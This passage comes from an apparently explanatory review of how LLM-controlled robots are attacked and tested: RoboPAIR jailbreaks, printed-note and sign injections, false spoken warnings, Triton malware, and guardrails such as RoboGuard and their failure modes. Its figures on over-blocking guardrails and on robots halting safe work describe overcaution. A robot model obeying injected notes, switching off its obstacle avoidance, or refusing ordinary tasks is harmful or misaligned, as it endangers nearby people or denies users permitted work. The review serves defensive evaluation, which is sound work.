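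Zhang and colleagues also tested two of the models on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, with ten trials per task. Harm occurred in more than 80% of trials. This supports the simulated result for simple events such as picking up a knife or knocking over a cup, but the sample is far too small to compare rates.

### Harm in words and harm in the physical state

In *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026), an attack succeeded if a vision-language model gave a wrong answer, an outcome further from physical harm. The study tested 13 models on 832 image-question pairs from seven areas, including driving, grasping and physics, and used no robot or physics simulator.

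Without any attack, the models were wrong 32.9% of the time on average. The strongest of 12 attack methods raised this to 64.8%. The attack success rate includes answers that the model would have got wrong anyway, so the increase of about 32 points better measures the attack's effect. The weakest method, which confined its changes to small regions of the image to keep them physically plausible, had a success rate of 33.0%, only 0.1 points above the error rate without an attack.

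Larger models were not much safer. Within one family, the model with 122 billion parameters answered more ordinary questions correctly than the one with 9 billion, but the strongest attack succeeded against each about 64% of the time. Such tests are practical to run on many models and can show which ones misread a scene, but not whether a wrong answer would cause physical movement. A robot might never act on the answer, or a controller might reject the resulting command.

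The two kinds of measure can disagree about the warehouse robot. If the LLM agrees to enter the forbidden zone but the software rejects the destination, a judge that reads only the LLM's reply would record a successful attack, while the simulator would record that the robot stayed outside. The opposite error, which is worse, would occur if the LLM wrote a refusal but still issued the drive command. The judge would then call the system safe even though the robot had entered the zone.

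For this reason, physical state is the better measure of harm, but someone has to define the harm in advance. *NRT-Bench* does not count a safety function that degrades without being lost, although an engineer would want to know about it. For the warehouse, testers could record the smallest distance between the robot and the line, which would show near misses as well as breaches. They should also keep the text, because the robot's position alone does not show why it stopped. Lee and colleagues use an LLM judge to find the turn at which an attack began to work, but leave it out of the main score.

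### A contest with simulated robots

Security companies have also begun to use simulated robots. VicOne (2026), a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro, ran the Physical AI Safety Stress Test, a contest at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Contestants attacked a digital twin, or simulated copy, of two small robots, Reachy Mini Lite and LeKiwi. Each team had its own isolated copy, so no attack could reach a live robot. The tasks covered prompt injection, poisoned models, misleading images, cloud services, communication between robot components, and firmware.

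VicOne reported that 16 teams achieved 25 solves, leaving only one challenge, on embedded systems, unsolved. The company concludes that attacks at many levels of a robot can change its behaviour. This is plausible, but the contest is weak evidence because organisers normally design such challenges to be solvable. Calculating an attack success rate would also require the number of attempts.

Three days after the contest opened, VicOne released a free extension for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator from NVIDIA. A developer can load a robot and its intended task, apply chosen attack scenarios, and repeat the test whenever the software changes. Repeating tests after every change is good practice, and it would be slow on a physical robot. However, VicOne sells a fuller version, and its own researchers organise the community that hosted the event, according to CTFtime, a website that lists such contests.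 The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) repeats the results and attributes them to the company.

### What simulators leave out

Contact between objects is one of the harder things to simulate. PyTorchKR's *SimReady 에셋으로 Isaac Sim에서 UR17G 팔이 캔을 옮기는 픽 앤 플레이스 만들기* (2026) summarises an NVIDIA tutorial in which a simulated arm moves a drinks can in Isaac Sim. The gripper's model passed the checks on its joints, but in one of the physics engines the accompanying benchmark skipped the test of closing the gripper and lifting an object. The can stood in a fixed place, and the arm used no camera. According to the tutorial, the result does not establish robustness on real hardware.

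Simulators are getting better at modeling physical contact. *Practice Makes Precise*, an NVIDIA article (Docca, 2026), describes researchers using them to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. But success at these tasks wouldn't show that a simulator correctly predicts the force of a robot arm on someone's hand.

Even a simple stop depends on the contact between wheels and floor. The robot in the earlier example needed about 1.4 metres to stop when it braked at 1 metre per second squared. If dust on the real floor reduced the braking to 0.7 metres per second squared, it would need about 1.9 metres. A simulator that used the higher braking value would show a safe stop every time, and running more trials would not reveal the error.

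Sensors and timing cause similar problems. A simulator stores the robot's exact position and may pass it to the controller, whereas a real robot has to estimate its position from noisy measurements. A simulator can also pause while the LLM generates a reply, but a real robot that keeps moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres if the reply takes two seconds.

*NRT-Bench* also leaves out people. Its mock console takes the place of a human supervisor, who could get tired, become suspicious or telephone the supposed manager to check an order. A human might catch attacks that the console allows, or approve requests that it would refuse, so nobody can say whether the results overstate or understate how well the attacks would work. Lee and colleagues also describe their plant as an abstract text simulator whose results concern how the LLM operators work together under attack, not reactor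 physics.

Industrial researchers have a partial remedy. In a test bed at NIST, real PLCs and network switches control a simulated Tennessee Eastman process. The controllers and network behave as they would in a plant, without the dangerous chemistry. A robotics team could similarly connect the warehouse robot's actual planner, map check and navigation controller to a simulated building. That would be a good test of whether the software rejects forbidden destinations, since the working robot runs the same software. Testing the stopping distance and the separate device that cuts power to the wheels would still require a real robot on a real floor.

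## Experiments on test beds with real machines

A test bed is real or partly real equipment that testers set up apart from any system in use. It has the floors, brakes and noisy sensors that a simulator can only approximate, and no customer loses power if something breaks. People in the room can still get hurt, and hardware is slow and expensive to work with, so these experiments are scarcer than simulated ones. Liu and colleagues list 58 studies of attacks on robots and related systems up to August 2026, and mark fewer than a third as having used a real robot.

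### What industry learned in the laboratory

In a laboratory assessment, as CPNI describes it, the team works on a copy of the control system that isn't connected to the real process, so they can usually test any part of it as long as they don't destroy it. The copy is often a backup or development system that the owner already has, which keeps the cost low. One researcher can spend several weeks on a single route of attack, whereas a whole assessment on site may last only a few weeks. The team can also use fuzzing, sending a program malformed data to try to crash it, which CPNI considers unacceptable on a working plant.

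Laboratory tests can still damage equipment or fill its databases with invalid data, so a backup system used for testing may need time to recover before it can serve as a backup again. CPNI also warns that a laboratory never fully represents the real site. The copy doesn't carry the normal workload and usually lacks the site's special connections, such as radio links and remote access for suppliers. With no operators there, the team can't learn how staff would react to an attack. Testing a spare copy of the warehouse robot in an empty hall would leave out the crowded wireless network, the other vehicles and the workers who might notice something odd.

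CPNI therefore recommends using a laboratory to find weaknesses in the control system itself, and a site visit to find out whether an attacker could reach them. The testers don't have to carry out a complete attack in one go. Suppose they have taken over one server from an office computer and shown that a second server is also vulnerable. CPNI thinks it reasonable to infer that an attacker could take over the second server from the office computer too, provided no firewall rule prevents it.

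That kind of inference is riskier with a language-controlled robot. Liu and colleagues give three conditions for a harmful request to have a physical effect: the model accepts it, the planner turns it into a matching plan, and the robot can carry the plan out. Many attacks that work on text fail the third condition because the robot can't reach the place, lacks the skill or is stopped by its own collision limits. A test bed can check all three conditions at once, but only if researchers let the robot move.

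### Two robot arms and a chemical plant at NIST

The NIST test bed that runs the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant on real control hardware also has a cell with two robot arms. Candell and colleagues wanted a faster process, because a disturbance in the chemical plant can take hours to become noticeable. The arms are small KUKA youBots that pass plastic balls between four stations, where timers simulate machining. They follow fixed sequences of movements and don't take commands in ordinary language.

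One PLC supervises the work. A separate safety PLC monitors an emergency stop button and a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects anyone reaching in from the front of the table. If either one trips, a relay loses power and triggers the robots' built-in emergency stop. But when an operator switches the cell to its "stop" mode, the system bypasses both so that people can work on the robots. A paper that mentions the cell's light curtain should also report this bypass.

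Candell and colleagues want to use this test bed mainly to measure how security products affect a working process, and secondarily how the process performs under attack. For the chemical plant, their measures include product quality, operating cost and the time it takes to shut down after a fault. The plant's reaction becomes more efficient as the pressure rises, so the controller keeps the reactor close to 3,000 kilopascals, the pressure at which the plant shuts down. A firewall that slowed the sensor readings could conceivably cause a shutdown even without an attacker.

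*Metrics and Key Performance Indicators for Robotic Cybersecurity Performance Analysis* (Zimmerman, 2017) sets out measurements for the robot cell that cover the manufacturing process, the robots, the network, the PLC and the servers, all taken at the same time. Researchers first record a baseline, then add a security measure and compare the results. They measure every part because a drop in output alone doesn't show what caused it. Zimmerman gives the example of a password that adds five seconds to an operator's work each time. The delay hardly matters on a machine that makes ten parts an hour, but it does on one that makes several parts a second.

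Robot testers could adopt this approach almost unchanged. Their test bed could log the LLM's plan, the result of the map check, the controller's commands, the power to the wheels and the measured position, all timed by one clock as at NIST. Testers could then tell what had stopped the warehouse robot at the line. NIST's virtual servers also let researchers restore a known good state between experiments. With an LLM, the reset has to include the conversation and any stored memory, or an attack in one trial could affect the next.

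### An industrial arm in a cage

Before robots took orders in natural language, researchers attacked them through software flaws. *Rogue Robots* (Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, 2017) reported tests on a standard industrial arm in a laboratory cage. The researchers assumed an attacker who could reach the arm's controller over a network or through its accessible ports but would not break open the case.

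The researchers identified three requirements that an attack might violate. The robot must sense and move accurately, must give operators correct information and let them stop it safely, and must not run a program that would damage its own parts. The possible harms were defective products, a broken robot, injured people and stolen industrial secrets. By combining several flaws they had found, the researchers showed how a remote attacker could cause each kind of harm. The arm was in a cage, so injury was inferred from the loss of control. That inference is fairly safe because an arm of this type follows its controller even if someone is in the way.

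Maggi and colleagues estimated how many factories an attacker could reach, which a caged arm can't show. They searched the records of services that scan the internet, without connecting to any of the machines themselves. They found 28 exposed robots, some of which allowed anonymous access, and more than 83,000 exposed industrial routers. These counts supply some of the information about connections that CPNI says a laboratory lacks.

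Maggi and colleagues also noticed that manufacturers were moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software and were selling robots designed to work beside people without a cage. These changes make an intruder in the controller more dangerous.

### The first measured jailbreaks of robots

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) provided the first measured case, using an attack program called RoboPAIR. The researchers tested three systems to which they had different levels of access. Dolphins, an NVIDIA driving model with public weights, takes a short video and a written request. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, ran with GPT-4o as its planner. The researchers knew how the planner worked but could not change the controllers beneath it. The Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, accepted only spoken requests. The researchers couldn't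 see which LLM it used, but concluded from its answers and release date that it was probably GPT-3.5.

The researchers tested every method on seven harmful tasks per system, with five trials per task, for a total of 35 trials on each system. The driving tasks included running a red light and driving into pedestrians. The tasks for both robots included blocking an emergency exit, entering a keep-out zone and colliding with a person. Besides RoboPAIR, the researchers tried direct requests, two kinds of handwritten attack, and PAIR, an older automated attack designed for chatbots. Two human experts checked the results.

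| System | What counted as success | Direct requests | Hand-written attacks | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | A written plan that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed it | 5 of 35 | 35 and 33 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | The robot executed actions that achieved the harmful task | 1 of 35 | 32 and 30 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | The robot physically performed the requested action | 3 of 35 | 34 and 31 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

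The three perfect scores in the last column differ in how much physical danger they demonstrate. No vehicle moved in the Dolphins tests, so that row belongs with the evidence from simulations and written answers. The Go2 did move, but the danger this demonstrates depends on the task. To "deliver a bomb", the robot dog only had to walk a short distance and sit down, which is harmless without a bomb. The Jackal's version of the task was to choose the most harmful place for one. Entering a keep-out zone is closer to a real hazard, because the rule forbids the movement itself. Each robot refused all five direct requests to do this, but RoboPAIR succeeded in all five trials on each. Five trials are few, but the result is strong evidence against relying on an LLM's refusal to keep the warehouse robot out of its forbidden zone.

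All five direct requests that succeeded on Dolphins were for one task, ignoring a stop sign. The model complied with every direct request for that task and with none for the other six.

PAIR did badly on the Jackal because it often led the planner to misuse the robot's functions, which supports Huang and colleagues' point that a jailbreak must also produce a valid command. This is little reassurance, because the hand-written attacks worked well, and Robey and colleagues themselves ask whether an automated attack is even necessary. Their conclusion that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned" is too strong, since the systems refused nearly all direct requests for harm. But their results show that those refusals were easy to get around.

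In another experiment, an attack made the Go2 switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in its path. The LLM could turn obstacle avoidance on and off like any other function of the robot. In NIST's cell, by contrast, the light curtain and the stop button send their signals to a separate safety PLC. Robey and colleagues told the robots' makers and leading AI companies about their findings before publishing them.

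### Printed notes and misleading signs

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection by printed note in 5,670 trials. They photographed plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on a table next to a Kinova robot arm. Three vision-language models received a photograph and an ordinary sorting request, and had to reply with an item, a basket, a list of steps and a brief explanation. An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket that the note's writer intended.

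Each model faced 20 different hostile notes in 1,800 trials. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly greeting in the same place never had this effect, so the attacks depended on the content of the notes, not just the presence of writing. Notes that included a claim of official authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the request was worded. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded with any model.

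More surprisingly, GPT-4o and Gemini did worst when the request spelled out the full sorting rule. Notes that proposed a different rule never worked with the simpler requests, but when the request included the full rule, they worked in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives a note something to overwrite. If that holds for other tasks, writing the boundaries of the forbidden zone into the warehouse robot's instructions might not protect it from a misleading sign.

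Despite its title, this study did not involve moving a robot arm. The models responded to photographs, and the Kinova arm only defined the workspace. Liu and colleagues still list it as a test on a real robot, which is a good reason to check how a study defines success before relying on such a list. The study provides solid evidence of what the models would plan from real camera images. It is a small step to infer that an arm could carry out those plans, because an arm can easily put a piece of fruit in the wrong basket. Inferring that a note could make an arm hit someone would be a much larger step.

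Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention, because its explanation didn't mention the note in most failed attacks. They also write that Qwen always complied when it did mention a note, but their figures contradict this. Attacks on Qwen failed in about 1,710 trials, and in 20.2% of those (about 345), it mentioned the note and rejected it. It mentioned the note and complied in about 90 trials, so it followed roughly a fifth of the notes it mentioned. The same calculation gives nearly 60% for Gemini and more than three quarters for GPT-4o. Qwen seems both to have mentioned the notes less often and to have rejected them more often when it did. A brief explanation is also weak evidence of what a model noticed, because the model may have read the note and left it out.

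In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to attack systems that control robotic vehicles. According to The Decoder, the attack worked both in simulation and with printed signs against a real robotic vehicle. In one driving scene, a sign led the model to begin a risky turn near pedestrians for whom it would normally brake, even though it still recognised them. The highest success rate, 95.5%, was against a different system, which tracks objects for drones, and does not apply to the vehicle.

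VLA models are vulnerable to printed material too, even when it contains no words. *TRAP* (2026) used a printed pattern, such as one on a tablecloth, to steer three VLA models that reason in steps before acting. It also tested a paper version in a real setting. Zhang and colleagues' trials with a Franka arm, described earlier, remain the clearest recent hardware result with a stated number of trials and a physical definition of harm, but they did not test resistance to deception.

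### Whether newer models do better

These experiments give no clear answer. RoboPAIR succeeded every time against the robots that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was much newer. But this is hardly a fair comparison, because the robots and the definitions of success were different. Robey and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they prepared attacks for the Go2 using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately. PAIR succeeded 17 times out of 35 with GPT-3.5 and 13 times with GPT-4, while RoboPAIR succeeded all 35 times with each. However, both sets of attacks targeted the same robot dog, and its own LLM had not changed.

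In the trials with printed notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than GPT-4o, and Qwen3-VL-32B was far harder, though both are newer than GPT-4o. Age clearly isn't the only factor, and all three models were already old when the study appeared in August 2026. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) covered more models, with 100 runs of each attack variant on five LLMs in a robot system built on ROS 2, a widely used software framework. Those attacks arrived through the robot's sensors, so their results wouldn't be comparable with RoboPAIR's either.

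The most useful experiment would repeat the seven tasks on a Jackal and a Go2 with a current LLM in place of the old one, and change nothing else. If the LLM resisted the 2024 attacks, the testers would still have to try new ones, because its developer may have trained it on the published examples.

### Reporting the conditions on the bench

Experiments on a test bed give more direct evidence than simulations of whether a command could injure someone. *When Prompts Control Robots*, a 2026 study of several robots working together, used a household simulator that does not model fire, injury or damage, so the study inferred the danger from the robots' actions. On a test bed, researchers can measure the speed of an arm, the force of its contact with a sensor, or how far a robot rolled past a line. They must still infer any injury from these measurements, because they won't deliberately injure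 anyone.

Real surroundings can also make an attack less effective. A sign must stay legible from different angles and distances, in changing light and while the robot is moving. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) notes that attacks using text in images often become less reliable when physical conditions vary. A fixed overhead camera, like the one Samarakoon and colleagues used, avoids most of these difficulties. Their attack might therefore succeed less often than they reported if the robot is moving and sees the note only briefly and from the side.

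Speed is the simplest condition to report, and it can change a test's result. Researchers run robots slowly near people for safety. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the warehouse robot would need about 10 centimetres to stop from 0.3 metres per second and 1.4 metres to stop from its working speed. A separate device that acted half a metre before the line would therefore pass every test at the lower speed but fail at the working speed.

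Papers should also state who was in the room, how close they were, and whether anything stood in for a person. People affect the robot's behaviour as well as the risk. In one of Robey and colleagues' trials, the Jackal picked out an area where two people were sitting. An LLM whose plans depend on whether people are present may act differently in an empty laboratory, and a sensor that detects people will have nothing to detect.

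Readers need to know which safety functions the robot had, what mode it was in, and whether the LLM could switch any of them off, not just that the functions were on. It would be best to run each attack with the functions off and nobody within reach, to see what the LLM would make the robot do, and again with them on, to see how much of that the robot still does. Even if the robot stops safely in the second test, the LLM may have given it a dangerous order every time, and an owner who later disables a troublesome sensor ought to know that.

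Someone in the laboratory is usually ready to press the emergency stop. If that person presses it just before the robot crosses the line, the researchers could count the trial as a failed attack, a successful attack or no result. They should choose a rule before the first trial and report how many times they applied it.

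## Tests of the safeguards between the model and the motors

A robot whose LLM obeys a harmful order may still stop safely, because other software and hardware stand between the LLM and the motors. To test those safeguards, engineers assume the LLM has failed and check what the robot does. Plant engineers likewise design a safety instrumented system to work even if the main controller is faulty or an intruder has taken it over.

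A second controller is not enough to achieve this, because a shared sensor, network or mistaken assumption can defeat both systems at once. For plants that combine the two systems, the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, recommends separate documents and test procedures, preferably separate design teams, and enough independence among the people who test them. On the warehouse robot, the engineers who wrote the planner should therefore not be the only ones to test the device that cuts power at the boundary. If they have misunderstood where the boundary is, they may build the same error into both.

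### Triton

In 2017, intruders installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes Triton as the first publicly reported malware to target a safety instrumented system. It says that nobody has confidently identified the victim, although E&E News named the company as Petro Rabigh in March 2019.

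According to E&E News, a safety controller shut down part of the plant in June for no obvious reason. Its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site and in the laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped while the engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong. This time investigators found the malware, and the plant stayed down for more than a week.

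The intruders probably did not want either shutdown. An indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) alleges that they designed Triton to disable the safety systems while the refinery appeared to run normally, which would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby. No court has tested these allegations. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the safe outcome to bugs in the malware that several controllers detected as an anomaly. The controllers helped by shutting the plant down when they detected an internal fault, but intruders who made fewer mistakes might have stayed hidden.

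A disabled safety system does not disrupt a plant that is running correctly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeats a US warning that the real danger comes from combining malware that disables safety systems with an attack on the process. At the refinery, investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the control system.

The intruders got in through ordinary security failures. A badly configured firewall gave them access to the corporate network, and the owner had not properly separated the safety controllers from other networks. They could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in programming mode. The FBI now advises owners to isolate safety networks, use one-way gateways for outgoing data and raise an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is in the programming position. Jeffries and colleagues also suggest protections that malware cannot rewrite, such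 as pressure relief valves and walls that contain spills.

They also want operators to consider whether an attack is the cause when a safety system fails without explanation, which nobody did in June. An owner whose warehouse robot keeps halting at random should consider this too, and check the cut-off device's settings before restarting the robot. Testers should find out on a test bed whether anyone can change those settings from the robot's own network. If so, the device is not independent, even if a diagram shows it as separate.

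### The robot's own safeguards

Robots have several safeguards comparable to a plant's safety system, but safeguards with the same name can be either separate circuits or functions that the LLM can switch off, like the Go2's obstacle avoidance.

| Safeguard | What it does | Independent of the LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | Keep the robot slow or gentle enough near people | Yes, if a separate safety controller enforces them and the LLM cannot change them |
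| Protective stop | Halts the robot when a sensor detects a person or a crossed boundary | Yes, if the sensor signals a separate controller |
| Emergency stop | Halts the robot when a person presses a button | Yes, if the button works without the planning software |
| Collision avoidance | Steers around obstacles or brakes for them | Often only in part, because it belongs to the navigation software |
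| Guardrail on plans | Blocks or changes a plan that breaks a rule | Separate from the planner, but it may contain an LLM of its own |

Engineers can test the first three safeguards with a stopwatch, a force sensor and a tape measure, as they would on any industrial robot. The guardrails are newer. Liu and colleagues collected 61 records of defences up to August 2026 and found that work concentrated on checking actions and monitoring the robot as it runs, with far less on protecting its memory or network.

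### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which checks a plan before the robot carries it out. The designer first supplies a description of the robot's functions and rules in ordinary language, such as not to harm anyone physically. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives the robot's current map, which lists objects, regions and the routes between them.

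A second LLM takes each rule in turn, reasons about what it means in that place, and writes a constraint in linear temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". If the map contains a person, the rule against harm may become "always, do not go to the person". Software joins the constraints for all *n* rules into a single formula:

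φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan must satisfy every constraint. The software converts the formula into a state machine and feeds it the planned actions one at a time. RoboGuard allows the plan if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Otherwise, it rejects the plan and falls back on the safety formula. The second LLM works from the rules and the map, not from the user's request, so it is hard for a jailbreak to reach it.

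Because the final check is ordinary computation, RoboGuard can guarantee that no approved plan violates φ_safe, but not that φ_safe is correct. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' illustrations, the LLM's reasoning calls for the robot to leave a doorway immediately, but the constraint it generates requires only that the robot leave eventually. A plan that satisfies this constraint could still keep the robot in the doorway for some time during a fire.

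### What the RoboGuard experiments found

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner on seven kinds of harmful behaviour. They worded each in ten ways and tried every wording in three types of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. Prompts from RoboPAIR, the automated attack used in the earlier jailbreak tests, produced harmful plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the researchers reran the attack directly against the guarded robot, the rate was 2.5%. It rose to 5.2% when the attacker could also see the map and RoboGuard's internal state. For direct requests, the reported rate fell from 1.25% to 0.1%, but one success in 210 trials would be about 0.5%, so the 0.1% figure needs explanation.

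Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a real Jackal, the wheeled robot from the jailbreak tests. RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when the guardrail was off and with none when it was on. They suggest that the real surroundings were easier than the simulated ones. Chance could also explain the result, since a guardrail that failed 2.3% of the time would stop all 35 attacks in about 44% of such experiments.

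The planner completed 100% of the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, both in simulation and on the Jackal. But each set contained only ten tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area. A guardrail that wrongly blocked one safe task in five, on average, would still have about an 11% chance of letting all ten through.

The weak point is the step where the second LLM writes the constraints. When the researchers stopped the second LLM from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. It reached 25.7% when they also made the LLM's output more random.

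Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they retested RoboGuard in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. RoboGuard let through harmful plans for 4 of 70 purely harmful instructions (5.7%) and 9 of 97 longer ones (9.3%), most of which mixed legitimate steps with a harmful one. They traced every such plan to an incorrect or incomplete constraint. In one case, the LLM had forbidden the robot to switch an oven off, when the danger was leaving it on.

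RoboGuard handled only 16.5% of the longer instructions correctly. A correct response usually meant carrying out the legitimate part and refusing the rest. Refusing a whole order that contains a harmful step is inconvenient but safe, so this result should not be read as a false-alarm rate. Taheri and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which scored 83.5% on instructions they wrote themselves. Their diagnosis of RoboGuard's problems is more persuasive than their ranking of the methods, because it agrees with what RoboGuard's own developers found.

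Both studies mainly used GPT-4o to write both the plans and the constraints. A plant engineer would worry that one weakness in the model could affect both outputs, as with the safety adviser in the simulated nuclear control room. For a fixed boundary like the one in the warehouse, the simple map check is better because it needs no second LLM. RoboGuard is more useful for hazards that nobody can mark in advance. In one trial on the Jackal, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard had no relevant constraint until the robot detected someone and added them to its map. RoboGuard then blocked the plan. It would not have protected a person the robot failed to recognise, whereas a scanner that stops the wheels only needs to detect that something is there.

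### Six guardrails on the same robot

Developers usually test a guardrail on tasks of their own choosing, which makes their results hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six guardrails in turn to the same simulated household robot. They gave it 300 harmful instructions under each of five types of attack, along with 300 safe tasks. The share of harmful instructions that ended in harm measures what each guardrail missed, and the share of safe tasks it blocked measures false alarms. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the planner:

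| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm occurred | False alarms | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan and a camera image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard | The plan and a camera image | 31.2% | 19.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
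| EMBGuard | The plan only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

In these rows, every reduction in harm comes with more false alarms. RoboSafe reduced harmful outcomes the most, by 88%, but it also reduced the number of safe tasks completed by 83%. It therefore protected people mostly by stopping the robot from acting.

Reducing harm does not always mean more false alarms. When Llama Guard checked only the wording of the request, harm occurred in 20.1% of cases and the false alarm rate was 2.7%, both lower than when it checked plans. This may not hold for other attacks, because all five types in the benchmark arrived through the user's instruction. A filter that checks only requests would miss a misleading sign on the warehouse wall.

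RoboGuard did much worse here than in its developers' tests, with harm in 23.9% of cases, though the tasks were different and covered household dangers such as fire and poisoning. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's demands for a new plan with keeping harm down, but they also report that it did not intervene at all in 82% of harmful cases. Intervening in the other 18% could have prevented harm in at most 18% of cases, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points. Either something else about the setup changed the robot's behaviour or the benchmark undercounted the interventions.

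Delays also limit what some guardrails can do. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, added almost no time, while RoboGuard took an average of 7.6 seconds per safe task and RoboSafe 22.8 seconds. A robot can stand still for several seconds while software examines its plan, but it cannot wait that long for a decision to brake. Even a very accurate guardrail with such a delay would therefore not replace the device at the boundary.

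### Robots that stop for no reason

A safeguard can also fail by stopping a robot that was operating safely. Plant engineers call this a spurious trip. It interrupts production, and restarting can create new hazards. Frequent trips also tempt staff to bypass the safety system.

Plants often reduce spurious trips by having sensors vote. Suppose each of three sensors has a probability *p* of giving a false alarm during some period. If the plant shuts down only when at least two sensors give an alarm, the probability of a spurious trip is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* at 1%, that is about 0.03%, and the plant can still shut down if one sensor is dead. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, so it does not apply to three microphones that all pick up the same false warning.

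Robots that listen for spoken warnings have this problem. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested four vision-language models as controllers of a simulated household robot. Each model received an image of a room, a task and a transcript of what the robot had heard. The researchers inserted short false warnings into the transcript. The robot was not asked to do anything harmful, and the attack succeeded if the model stopped work as a precaution.

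With ordinary instructions, the five most effective warnings halted the models in 45% to 84% of trials. Steinberg and Gal then tried six sets of defensive instructions. When told to treat everything they heard as unreliable, the models halted in 1.7% to 30% of trials. But Qwen3-VL-32B still failed to proceed with its task in 98% of trials, mostly because it acknowledged the warning instead.

That 98% overstates the effect of the attack, because Qwen already failed to continue in about two thirds of ordinary trials. The false warning added only 31.5 percentage points. The defensive instruction alone caused most of the failures, but an owner who tested only for hard stops would have concluded that it worked very well.

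The same instruction made the models ignore real danger. All four responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%. They may not have been much better without it, because descriptions of a hazard halted the robot in only about 2% to 11% of trials across all the sets of instructions. A true warning and a false one can use identical words, and a model that reads only a transcript often can't tell which is true.

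These tests covered decisions in simulation, with no motors or real microphones, but they are good evidence against using an LLM as the emergency stop, since it can both halt without cause and miss a real hazard. Steinberg and Gal recommend safeguards outside the LLM, such as hardware interlocks or checks on who is speaking, but they did not test any. Voice checks would have a serious drawback in the warehouse, where the person who sees the danger may be a visitor whose voice the robot doesn't know.

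An emergency stop button doesn't check identity either, and factories accept the occasional needless stop because a missed one could kill someone. But whoever presses the button has to be nearby, and it usually stays pressed in, so staff can see why the machine stopped. A false warning in a transcript may leave no such trace, and an attacker who has compromised a cloud speech service could send it to a whole fleet at once.

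### When stopping is dangerous

All of this assumes that stopping a machine makes it safe. That is mostly true of the warehouse robot, because its brakes can hold it on a level floor when it loses power. A legged robot that loses power may collapse, possibly onto a person or down a flight of stairs. If a rigid pole of length *L* topples from upright, its tip hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second. A humanoid would crumple rather than fall like a pole, but nobody should be standing next to it. Except on stairs, cutting power to a low robot dog is less dangerous because it doesn't have as far to fall.

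Machinery engineers distinguish between cutting power at once, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping under control with the power left on. A humanoid normally needs one of the two controlled stops so that it can sit or kneel. Sitting or kneeling requires working motors, balance sensors and software to coordinate them, so the safety system cannot be a simple switch that works independently of the rest of the robot.

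Designers could still keep the LLM out of the stop by putting the software for sitting down in a separate controller that accepts no instructions from the planner. The stop would cut the power only once the robot is on the ground. Testers would then have to trigger it at awkward moments, such as mid-stride, on a slope or with a load in the robot's hands, and measure where the robot ends up. They would also need to know what happens if the balance controller has failed, when a fall may be unavoidable and people will be safe only if they are far enough away.

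Losing power can make a robot's arms dangerous as well as its legs. An arm that holds a heavy part may drop it when the gripper loses power, and MammoBot's patients could fall if its arms went limp. A hazard analysis has to establish the safe state for each task before anyone can test whether the robot reaches it.

### Rules against tampering

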